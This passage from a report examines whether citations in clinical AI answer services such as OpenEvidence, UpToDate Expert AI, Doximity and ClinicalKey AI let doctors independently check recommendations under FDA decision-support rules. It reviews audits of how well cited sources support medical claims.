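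| D | Case reports, preclinical data, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

The company based the feature on GRADE, the method that Cochrane, the World Health Organization and most major guideline writers use to rate evidence. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from the rival vendor iatroX, describes the full method as one in which reviewers assess each important outcome separately and document their judgments on five possible weaknesses, including publication bias, usually over weeks or months. As a competitor, iatroX has reason to stress the contrast, but the difference between rating outcomes and rating an answer is substantial. For example, a single letter could not show that an answer about a blood thinner rests on strong evidence that it prevents strokes but weak evidence about bleeding in patients over 90.

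An A from EvidenceGrade also isn't equivalent to a "high" rating in GRADE, because the company defines an A by the best study design achievable for the question. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023), which trained software to do a similar job, collected 13,440 GRADE ratings from Cochrane reviews. Only 14% were high, and 54% were low or very low.

EvidenceGrade helps somewhat with independent review. If the grade comes with details such as each study's size and design, as in the chemotherapy example that meets the FDA's criteria, a doctor can check them against the abstracts and decide which references to read more closely. A grade of D would also be a useful warning when an answer sounds confident.

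But a grade for the evidence doesn't show that the answer reports that evidence correctly or applies it to the right patient. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026), from the maker of another medical search tool, separates the quality of the evidence from the quality of the answer for this reason. In the apixaban case, the answer that cited the ARISTOTLE trial could earn an A because the trial was large and randomized. The relevance score might not reveal the problem either, since the trial included patients like the 78-year-old. The doctor would see a top grade beside a dose twice what the label recommends.

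The grade is also a model's judgment, so a doctor might want to review its basis too. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, presents it as saving physicians from looking into sample sizes and author biases themselves. That helps a busy doctor, but it means the software being reviewed does part of the review. EvidenceGrade helps with Criterion 4 when it guides a doctor to the right paper, but a doctor who reads only the letter grade is trusting another output without checking its basis.

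The company describes the graded papers as evidence "cited in—and used to inform—every answer." Saying that the papers inform every answer is a claim about citation faithfulness, which scoring the papers for quality doesn't test.

### The reference audit and the time needed to read

OpenEvidence does very well on the most basic test of a citation, whether the source exists. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations it returned for 150 standardized prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals, although the mix of journals varied by specialty.

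Because a sample of that size contained no fabrications, the true rate is probably below one in 1,600, if the citations can be treated as independent. That is a clear improvement on the general models Kim and colleagues tested, which gave some references that matched no publication. But Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the references supported the clinical claims.

The 150 answers in the audit had 4,979 references, an average of about 33 per answer. At around 240 words a minute, a clinician would need more than half an hour to read 33 abstracts of 250 words each, and about nine hours to read the full papers if they averaged 4,000 words.

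Doctors have far less time than that. Common Sense Family Doctor describes an observational study from around 2000 in which family physicians spent an average of less than two minutes looking for an answer to a clinical question. The post treats more than five minutes as too slow to be useful during an appointment. Two minutes divided among 33 references is less than four seconds each.

Inline markers let a doctor check an answer without reading everything it cites, provided the doctor can tell which sentence the decision depends on. The marker leads to the reference behind that sentence, and reading two or three abstracts takes only a few minutes. Markers help less when several references follow one sentence, or when the answer leaves out a caution and so has no marker for it. A longer list may also be more complete, but given the FDA's advice on overload, a vendor would have a better case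 that doctors can review the basis of an answer if it put three well-chosen references at the top and the other 30 below.

### A dangerous dose and a misapplied study

The University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and fellow pharmacists reviewed OpenEvidence's answers about medicines and found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. OpenEvidence also answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply. The study appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* on practical uses of AI.

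A doctor's chance of catching a wrong dose by opening the citation depends on what the service cited. If it cited the drug's label, a doctor who found the dosing section would see that the numbers disagreed. A paper that used the higher dose for a different condition, or only as a first dose, could appear to confirm the mistake. A general review might not give a dose, and the doctor would have to notice that and look elsewhere. The safest check is to look up the label whether or not the answer cites it, but then the doctor is relying on a separate source rather than the service's citations. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools together with other resources.

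The miscarriage error should be easier to catch. An abstract normally describes a study's participants and their treatment, so a doctor who opened it could compare them with the patient's case. But a doctor working outside their specialty might miss a subtle mismatch, such as a difference in the stage of pregnancy or the type of miscarriage. A doctor who caught the error would still have to find the right study, because the citation would not lead to it.

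As in the apixaban case, an answer can be wrong for the patient even when every citation is sound. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which covered 11 early evaluations, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the service's limitations. It also found that the service performed best on structured questions covered by guidelines, and often reinforced clinical decisions without changing them. A doctor may see little reason to open the references when the answer confirms their plan.

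A study by Surbaugh and colleagues, reported in Pharmacy Times (2026), found OpenEvidence's dosing advice to be much better. OpenEvidence accurately answered 95% of questions about long-acting injectable antipsychotics, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. Most of the errors across the four tools tested involved missed doses. OpenEvidence made only one mistake, which implies a test of about 20 questions, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 75% to nearly 100%. The Wisconsin examples show that serious dosing errors happen, and this study suggests that they may be uncommon, at least for one class of drugs, but doctors still need to be able to recognize them.

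### The dispute over the NYU comparison

The most public argument about OpenEvidence has been over whether it is more accurate than general-purpose models. On June 12, 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine*. According to Palmer, they used 500 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge, 500 conversation-based questions released by OpenAI, and 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. They typed every question into OpenEvidence by hand because they had no automated access.

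OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI, another service for clinicians, did worse than models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on all three sets. On the physicians' questions, OpenEvidence tied with Google's AI-generated search results. Eric Oermann, the senior author, questioned the assumption that retrieving good medical content improves answers, since a system can retrieve the wrong references.

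OpenEvidence said the study's authors had an "obvious conflict of interest" because NYU doctors were developing their own clinical model. It also objected that public test questions and answers may end up in a model's training data. Nadler said the study compared models trained on the answers with one whose developers had chosen not to train on them. He added that a test developed by an AI company may favor that company's models.

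The concern about training data is legitimate, and the authors acknowledged it, but it can't explain the result on the 100 physicians' questions, which were never public. For those questions, the company objected instead that the authors had not been transparent about how they selected them. In September, after Nadler had dismissed multiple-choice benchmarks, the company announced that a new model had earned the first perfect score on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice medical questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). It released three new models at the same time, so the earlier studies may not reflect how the service performs now.

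Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The group published a preprint less than two weeks later, with Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) as lead author. The company supplied more than 600 questions that its users had asked. Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and verifiability.

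Feng suggested that the two studies might have disagreed because they chose questions and evaluated answers differently. Oermann noted that NYU physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Each study took its questions from people who already used one of the two kinds of system, and that kind did better. Neither study shows which kind is more accurate in general, and in NOHARM, a later test of harmful advice, the clinical services did better than the general models.

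The accuracy results matter less for Criterion 4 than the publicity suggests, because a less accurate service could be easier to review than a more accurate one. Of the results from the two studies, the verifiability rating therefore comes closest to the legal question, and it favors OpenEvidence.

Such a rating measures how easy the physicians who scored an answer thought it would be to check. This is useful because a doctor can't review sources that are missing, vague or hard to find. Physicians can also distinguish a correct answer from a well-supported one. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study, 11 clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but scored the service at 75% for argument and evidence.

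A verifiability rating can't establish that the cited papers support the answer, that the model used them, or that a doctor between appointments would open them. A physician could reasonably give an answer full marks because every sentence links to a paper in a major journal, even if one sentence gives a different dose from the paper it cites.

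## Other vendors' designs and the industry's argument to the FDA

A service can help doctors notice when an answer disagrees with its source by changing what the citation leads to. Wolters Kluwer links its answers to reference articles written by its own experts, Doximity has physicians review some of its answers, and Elsevier shows the passage each citation refers to.

### UpToDate Expert AI

UpToDate, a medical reference work from Wolters Kluwer, has been on the market for 30 years and has more than 3 million clinician users. In September 2025 the company launched UpToDate Expert AI, which answers typed questions. Executives say it draws only on UpToDate's own expert-written articles, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*.

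HIT Consultant (2025) reports that a clinician can inspect the assumptions and sources behind each recommendation, a step-by-step rationale, and links to the UpToDate articles. The assumptions could be especially useful. If an answer about the 78-year-old's apixaban dose listed "no interacting drugs" as an assumption, the doctor could correct it without opening any source. The links should also help, because an article on how to prescribe apixaban would probably put the conditions for the lower dose next to the usual dose, which the ARISTOTLE abstract does not do.

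This design largely avoids the paywall problem, as long as customers who buy the assistant can also read the articles. The FDA accepts information from the developer as a source, so it probably doesn't matter that the doctor is checking Wolters Kluwer's software against Wolters Kluwer's text. The statute requires the professional's review to be independent but sets no rule about who must own the source. But if an UpToDate article is out of date, the answer will match the article and both will be wrong.

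Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the future of clinical knowledge* says that clinicians "can see how an answer was formed." A rationale on the screen shows this only if it matches what the system did. If a language model wrote the rationale, the model could have produced it to justify an answer it reached some other way, as can happen with citations. The links also don't show clinicians which relevant articles the search missed.

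Wolters Kluwer (2025) calls the product a "clinical decision support (CDS) solution" in its launch release. That description would make it hard for the company to argue that the product is only educational, but it doesn't determine whether the product is exempt.

### Doximity's PeerCheck

Doximity, an online professional network for US physicians, offers them an AI service called Doximity Ask. Doximity's head of clinical AI, Mullie (2026), argues in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* that reliability depends partly on whether a physician can understand where an answer came from, evaluate the evidence and see what remains uncertain. This is close to the purpose of Criterion 4, although Mullie presents it as a point about good design, not law.

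Doximity's PeerCheck program adds other physicians' judgment by inviting them to review AI answers in their own areas of expertise. They assess accuracy, strength of evidence and potential bias, according to Doximity's *PeerCheck™*. The company now counts more than 11,000 physician experts in the program, which concentrates on the questions doctors ask most often. The top of a reviewed answer shows the reviewers' names, with links to their profiles, and the date of the last review.

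A doctor can therefore see whether a cardiologist or a dermatologist approved an answer about apixaban, and whether the review came before a change in the guidelines. The name and date don't show whether the reviewer opened the references or had doubts about part of the answer. Coverage is also uneven. Reviewers would likely reach a question about standard apixaban dosing early, but may never reach one about a patient who also takes a rarely used drug. Doctors probably need the most help with unusual questions like this, and if no one has reviewed the answer, they have only the citations to check.

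PeerCheck does not fit the statute well. Congress required that the software enable "such health care professional," meaning the one who receives the recommendation, to review its basis. A specialist's approval may make the answer more accurate, but it also gives the treating doctor a reason to accept it without looking at the evidence.

### ClinicalKey AI

Elsevier, which publishes medical journals and textbooks, built ClinicalKey AI as a retrieval system that uses several language models, according to the Medical Library Association's *Product Spotlight*. Each citation has a "Show Details" menu that opens "the relevant excerpt of the content from which the response was created," according to the *ClinicalKey AI Get Started Guide* (2026).

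Of the three, this most directly helps a doctor check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A doctor can read a 120-word excerpt in about half a minute and compare it with that sentence. If the answer put metformin's cutoff at an eGFR of 45 and the excerpt from the label put it at 30, the mistake would be obvious. With a link to the whole label, the doctor would first have to find the right section.

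Elsevier's description also makes a claim about faithfulness, but the excerpt can't prove that the model relied on the passage it was given. The excerpt may also leave out an exception elsewhere in the document. On its product page, *ClinicalKey AI*, Elsevier promises traceability to the exact paragraph, so a doctor can read the surrounding text. But the service also draws on abstracts from more than 1,100 journals, and for those the surrounding text may be only the rest of the abstract.

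The same page describes a feature that rewords closed questions to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. "Is 5 mg right for this patient?" might become "Which dose is right for this patient?", which could bring up the dose-reduction rule that the original wording would have missed. But the doctor would need to see the new wording, because the system retrieves evidence for that question rather than the one the doctor typed.

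*ClinicalKey AI*, the product's entry in the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) registry, tells clinicians not to "rely solely" on the responses and to verify all of them against primary sources. This warning is weaker than the statute, under which the maker must not intend clinicians to rely *primarily* on a recommendation. A doctor who gave the software's answer most of the weight and glanced at one excerpt would comply with the warning, but the exemption excludes that kind of reliance.

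### ChatGPT for Clinicians

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 for verified clinicians in the United States. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a service with clinical search and citations that is "intended to support, not replace, professional judgment." OpenAI also says clinicians should independently verify information as appropriate.

The wording resembles the statute's, but the citations are better evidence of OpenAI's intent than an instruction to verify is. TechTarget reports that users can also build custom versions of ChatGPT and connect other apps to it. The material behind an answer could then differ between clinicians, and OpenAI may not have chosen it.

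OpenAI's policy paper *Keeping Patients First* offers principles meant to work within the existing system, in which the FDA regulates devices and the states regulate medical practice. It acknowledges the FDA's role but does not state whether OpenAI's own product is a device.

### What the industry has said about citations

It is hard to find public statements from these vendors about whether their services are devices, and none of the companies appears to have argued to the FDA that inline citations satisfy Criterion 4. Trade groups made most of the industry's case in comments on the agency's 2017 and 2019 drafts, before cited-answer services existed. Their comments mostly concern disclosure in general.

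The nearest thing to an argument that citations are enough came from hospitals, who buy this software. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on FDA Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) asked the FDA to clarify that software meets the criterion as long as the information is accessible, for example through a link to a separate webpage, "regardless of whether the HCP chooses to access the information." (HCP stands for health care professional.)

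The statute gives this argument some support, because the test is what the maker intends to enable, and a maker can't force anyone to click. But the association was referring to the information on the FDA's list at the time, which covered the software's purpose, users, inputs and the basis for the recommendation. The association's link would lead to an explanation of the software, while an inline citation usually leads to a journal article. And if a vendor knows that almost nobody opens its links, it can less easily maintain that it doesn't intend doctors to rely primarily on the answers.

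The Consumer Technology Association (2018), whose members include digital health companies, agreed that makers should identify their sources and that users should be able to understand them. Like athenahealth, it objected to requiring that the sources be public. It also pointed out that software may extrapolate from published information to a recommendation that no single source contains, a problem that now applies to every AI answer that combines several papers. The association thought such software should still qualify if an informed clinician who evaluated the same information would probably extrapolate the same way.

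That condition is sensible, but citations alone can't show that an answer meets it. Suppose an answer cites one study showing that a drug raises apixaban levels and another showing that higher levels cause more bleeding, then recommends a lower dose. Both citations could be accurate, but the recommendation would still be an inference, because neither study tested it. The doctor can review that step only if the answer presents it as an inference and explains it.

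### How much of the algorithm to disclose

In August 2017, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group that also includes clinical societies, health care payers and patient organizations, published 40 pages of voluntary guidelines for developers of "medium-risk" software. Comstock's *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software* summarizes the coalition's test as three questions: Is the software transparent about how it generates recommendations? Does the intended user know enough to decide without it? Does the user have enough time to reflect?

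Thompson (2017), one of the lawyers who led the coalition, argued in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software* that governments should require advance approval only when a product could do serious, irreversible harm and its users can't protect themselves with ordinary diligence. Power tools injure about 125,000 Americans a year but don't need such approval. A new drug does, because a user might have to read thousands of pages of test data to judge its safety. By contrast, Thompson argued, a clinician who can see the software's clinical logic and the patient's data "can independently assess the result and validate any recommendation that is suspicious."

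That quotation has a weak point, since a wrong dose from a respected trial, with a working link, may not look suspicious. Thompson's standard is also hard for a language model to meet, because a list of references doesn't show the user the logic the software applied. Thompson acknowledged that transparency was harder to define for machine learning, and the guidelines proposed five steps for developers while researchers worked on the problem. The coalition also wanted extra validation when software takes over decisions from professionals in any substantial way, so it did not claim that disclosure always makes testing unnecessary.

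A few months later, other trade groups asked for less. *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Mulero, 2018) quotes AdvaMed, the device makers' association, as saying that transparency should focus on the information underlying a recommendation "rather than the algorithm itself." Health IT Now, a coalition that promotes health software, argued that Congress wanted the data, not the algorithms that process them, to be transparent to the user. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson and CDS Coalition Discuss the FDA's Draft Guidance*, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition's own comment allowed for insights that the professional might never have reached alone, provided the user has "access to the factual basis."

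This reading of "basis" would favor vendors of cited answers, because their references are the underlying information. But the depression tool in the FDA's 2026 examples also drew on clinical studies, and it failed partly because it didn't show which studies best matched the patient.

The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, wanted much more disclosure. In *NCHR Comments FDA's Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), it argued that a plain-language description can't show whether a professional would depend too heavily on the software. It asked for detailed information about algorithms, data sources and the processing steps between them.

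Regulators and independent researchers could use those details to find flaws, but a doctor choosing a dose at an appointment probably could not. The doctor could not learn why a language model wrote "5 mg" even from a complete list of its billions of parameters. The center's request makes more sense as a case for outside testing than as a way to help clinicians review individual answers.

### The 2023 petition

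On February 6, 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw its September 2022 guidance. Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* lists seven main points, none of which concerns sources or citations. The coalition argued chiefly that the FDA had replaced the statute's plain language with its own interpretation, bypassed the procedure Congress set for bringing exempt software back under regulation, and intruded on the states' authority over medical practice. It also said the agency's own records showed no public health problem to solve.

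The argument about procedure applies only to software that meets all four criteria, so the dispute still depends on what the criteria mean. The coalition had a good case on single recommendations, since the statute covers software that provides "recommendations" and doesn't require a list of options. It had much less to say against the FDA's reading of Criterion 4.

The clean safety record is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the device rules don't require makers of exempt software to report injuries. The National Center for Health Research had pointed to intravenous nutrition software that was once exempt from FDA review and was later subject to a high-risk recall. The FDA's 2019 draft nevertheless listed such software as an example of Non-Device CDS.

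Critics could fairly ask the FDA for evidence too. In its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee asked what the agency had found between its 2019 draft and its 2022 guidance to justify widening the guidance's reach. It also asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias, including any reports of harm to patients.

The coalition wrote again in June 2023, this time to Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner. The 2026 revision gave the coalition much of what it wanted on single recommendations. The coalition had also complained about the limited opportunity to comment, and it got no more opportunity with the revision.

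### Physicians' professional speech

Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, makes a constitutional argument that would limit Congress as well as the FDA. FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment* reports that she filed her own petition against the 2022 guidance as a private citizen and a patient. Her argument in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech* (2024) starts from the fact that much of medicine is speech, such as giving a diagnosis or advising a patient. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. The government must therefore show at least that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it if it restricts such speech because of its content.

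Evans then extends this protection to the information that doctors use to form their advice. She objects that the FDA accepts material as "medical information" only if it is independently verified, reliable and supported by evidence. By her account, 82–90% of clinical decisions rest on evidence that would not meet that standard. Doctors already weigh case reports and their experience with past patients. In her view, the FDA can't treat the same material as too dangerous for them once software helps sort it, unless the agency first produces evidence of serious harm. She argues that the exemption respects this limit by leaving software to the medical profession when doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

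The FDA could answer that device rules apply to the company selling the software and leave doctors free to say what they like to patients. *NIFLA* concerned a California law that made clinics post a notice, which is very different from requiring a manufacturer to test a product. Evans replies that controlling what information reaches doctors also controls what they can say, and cites the Court's 2011 statement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and disseminating information is speech. Even if courts agreed, her argument would best protect a cited-answer service when the doctor remains in charge of it. That depends on whether the doctor can review the basis of the answer, so the free-speech argument doesn't let a vendor avoid the independent-review criterion.

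Evans thinks the FDA asked for too little on that criterion. She reads the statute as giving the FDA oversight of any tool if a professional could not understand or critique the basis of its recommendations. The 2022 guidance let developers summarize their methods and offered "AI/ML techniques" as an example, as the 2026 version still does. Telling a doctor that a deep neural network uses such techniques explains almost nothing, and Evans warns that this leniency could let black-box software escape the oversight Congress intended. The leniency also gives developers less reason to make their tools easier to understand.

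## Tests of whether cited sources support medical answers

A vendor's disclosures and licenses do little for a doctor if the cited source doesn't support the answer. Researchers check for support by splitting answers into single statements and comparing each one with its sources. The best-known early study tested models that are now obsolete, but its way of counting failures helps interpret newer results.

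### SourceCheckup

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University built SourceCheckup, software that checks whether the sources cited by a language model support its medical statements. They published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Four of the researchers had described the preprint's results in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024).

The software generated 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for physicians, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered them and listed their sources. The software then split each answer into statements and compared each statement with each source in that answer, which made more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. A statement counted as supported if at least one of those sources backed it.

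That rule is lenient toward services with inline citations. If a sentence cites source 2 but only source 4 supports it, the sentence passes, even though a doctor who clicked the citation would find no support for it.

GPT-4 judged whether the sources supported the statements. To check its reliability, the team had physicians review hundreds of statements against their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a consensus evens out individual physicians' unusual judgments and so is easier to agree with than any one physician.

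GPT-4 with web search did best of the five systems. Sources supported about 70% of its statements, and slightly more than half of its answers had support for every statement. The other four models answered without searching and often gave web addresses that didn't work. Only about 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. The models did best on questions from the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate and worst on those from Reddit, where sources fully supported only 30% of answers even for GPT-4 with web search. Doctors' questions are probably more like the UpToDate set, so the overall rates may somewhat underestimate how often sources would support answers in a service that only clinicians use.

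In one answer, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. In another answer, GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the paper it cited concluded the opposite.

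The Stanford researchers thought these results posed a problem for regulation. The FDA distinguishes sites that report known medical information from devices that interpret a patient's data, and a model whose statements go beyond its sources doesn't fit easily in the first category.

### From statements to whole answers

The two rates for GPT-4, about 70% of statements and about half of answers, are easy to confuse. *How Accurate Are Large Language Models at Citing Medical Literature?*, a docslounge newsletter, reports that the best models support "only roughly half of their medical claims," which appears to be the rate for answers.

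An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each of ten statements has a 90% chance of support, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten have it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a service that supports 90% of its statements would fully support only about 35% of its ten-statement answers and about 12% of its twenty-statement answers. To fully support 90% of its ten-statement answers, it would need to support about 99% of its statements.

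Statements in one answer usually aren't independent, because they come from the same search. If the search returns the wrong papers, several statements are likely to lack support at once. If 90% of statements are supported and every answer has ten statements, the share of fully supported answers could range from 0%, when every answer contains exactly one unsupported statement, to 90%, when all the unsupported statements are in the same 10% of answers.

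SourceCheckup's results suggest that unsupported statements often cluster in the same answers. If each statement had a 70% chance of being supported, independent of the others, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but about half of GPT-4's answers were. If failures cluster, a doctor who spot-checks an answer and finds one bad citation has reason to distrust the rest, and finding a good one is mildly reassuring. The doctor would learn nothing about the other citations from checking one if failures were independent.

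Which rate matters depends on how the doctor uses the answer, because a doctor looking up a dose needs only the sentence that gives it to be right, while one following a whole treatment plan needs every step to be right.

### What retrieval did to the answers

SourceCheckup compared finished answers with their sources. Kim and colleagues examined the steps before the finished answer, and whether retrieval improved the answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions, once with retrieved passages and once without. Half of the questions came from patients and half resembled those on the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the resulting 800 answers.

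The experts first assessed the search results. Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant to the essential points of the reference answer, and for 31% of questions none were relevant. Together, the 16 passages covered a third of the essential points.

Next, the experts looked at which passages the models cited. About 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43% of those Llama cited. Choosing passages at random would have given 22%. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited just over a quarter.

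Finally, the experts judged the answers themselves. They marked each statement true or false, and checked whether the answer covered the essential points.

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers covering every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

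These declines are small. The largest for GPT-4o is 12 answers out of 200, and chance could explain some of it. But retrieval did not make answers more accurate here, although people often give that as a reason for using it. It did help on the essential points for which GPT-4o had a supporting passage and cited it, where coverage rose from 68% to 72%.

In the same data, errors clustered in some answers. With retrieval, 95% to 97% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a source were true. Answers averaged about 20 statements, so independent errors would have left 37% to 56% of answers free of mistakes, but 62% had none.

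Some mistakes came from the retrieved text. GPT-4o without retrieval correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't apply to the question. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as a standard dose. A doctor who opened the prolactin source would find the limit of 25 and might accept the wrong answer as correct.

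Relevance in this sense differs from citation support. Kim and colleagues tested a basic retrieval system with models from 2024, and commercial services may search much better.

### Results for newer models

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to SourceCheckup and uses a stricter test. The researchers tested fourteen newer models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes prevention. They gave each model the relevant sections of four US practice guidelines and told it to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A separate model then judged whether the quotation, read alone, supported everything in the claim.

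This is close to what a hurried doctor could check on the screen. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Claims supported after a search of the sections the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
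| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Most models could copy a sentence accurately, but they often chose one that covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week. When the researchers had a model search the sections again, it found the missing evidence for most such claims. A doctor with the whole section open could confirm far more than one who saw only the quotation. That is a reason for services that show excerpts, such as ClinicalKey AI, to make the surrounding text easy to open.

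SourceCheckup accepted support from anywhere in any listed source, so its 70% from 2024 is more fairly compared with the last column than with GPT-5.4's 76%. Most figures in that column are much higher, which suggests that models have improved more than the 76% implies. But a doctor who had only the quotations would find full support for fewer whole answers. If claims failed independently, the quotations would fully support only about half of GPT-5.4's answers, which averaged about 2.4 claims each, and about one in 20 of Claude Opus 5's.

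Newer models haven't improved on every test. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked claims against the articles that models cited for them and found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but hallucinated at a similar rate. The results depended heavily on the instructions for formatting citations. Zhang and colleagues also got better support from most models by telling them that quotations must cover every point of a claim. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), physicians reviewed a sample of citations weighted toward suspect claims. They judged 30% unsupported for a model trained only on outcomes and 5% for a version whose training took its evidence into account. A vendor can therefore substantially improve how well citations support claims through its prompts and training, and those choices may also be evidence of its intended use.

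Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did much worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for their automated judge's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the checkable cited statements, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 21% made factual claims without a citation. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages contained. The overviews are a consumer product that searches the open web, so these rates don't apply to services for doctors that search journals and guidelines.

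Services built for doctors are harder to assess, and no one appears to have published how often OpenEvidence's citations support its answers. Lotan and colleagues tested whether its references exist. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin librarians' group, describes work by Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who ran drug-treatment questions through OpenEvidence and found inaccuracies in how it summarized its sources. Test questions like these can show that such errors happen, but not how common they are in everyday use.

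The physicians' rating of OpenEvidence as the easiest service to verify is weaker evidence than it seems. In the main analysis of *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the physicians saw the answers without their citations. OpenEvidence also led in a smaller group who saw the citations, but physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on all five measures, which left little time to read sources. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed on verifiability only slightly more than chance would predict.

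*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. Only 22 of the studies checked evidence at a fine-grained level, such as claim by claim, and only 17 evaluated a system in or near clinical use.

### How strict the judge is

Support rates also depend on who judges support. In a sample of 100 statements from Google's overviews, human coders rated 67% as supported, while the automated judge rated 54% as supported. Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training rate 100 claims against article abstracts on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. Each person's ratings matched the group's final consensus on only 54 to 69 of the claims. Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement between two human annotators,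 and between those annotators and an automated judge, perhaps because they asked a narrower question about short quotations.

Many disagreements over whether a source supports a claim are about inferences. One claim in *MedAgent-R1* was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment, but the source said only that the drug is "not recommended if eGFR < 30." Physicians accepted 82% of such one-step inferences, while GPT-5.5, the automated judge, accepted 68%.

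The physicians' approach is closer to how doctors read, and a judge that rejects every inference will make a service look worse than it is. But such inferences can fail. For a patient on metformin with an eGFR of 40, the same reasoning would miss the label's advice to reassess the drug below 45. Doctors can make the inference safely if they know the drug. Otherwise, they need a source that covers the patient's actual value.

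### Failures that opening the link would reveal

Zhang and colleagues classified the problems with the quotations. Across the fourteen models, the judge examined 7,049 claims with exact quotations and found that the quotation did not fully support 3,145 of them. In 87% of those, the model had added a detail that the quotation didn't contain. It had overstated the strength of a recommendation in 293 cases and widened the population in 115. Only two of the 7,049 quotations contradicted their claims.

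It is usually easy to catch an answer that extends a recommendation to patients its source doesn't cover. If a guideline recommends a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes, and the answer recommends one for all adults of that age, a doctor who opens the guideline will see "with diabetes" in the same sentence. The defibrillator answer had a similar mismatch, in equipment rather than patients. Anyone who read the source with that difference in mind would have noticed it, but nobody would have had time to do so during a cardiac arrest.

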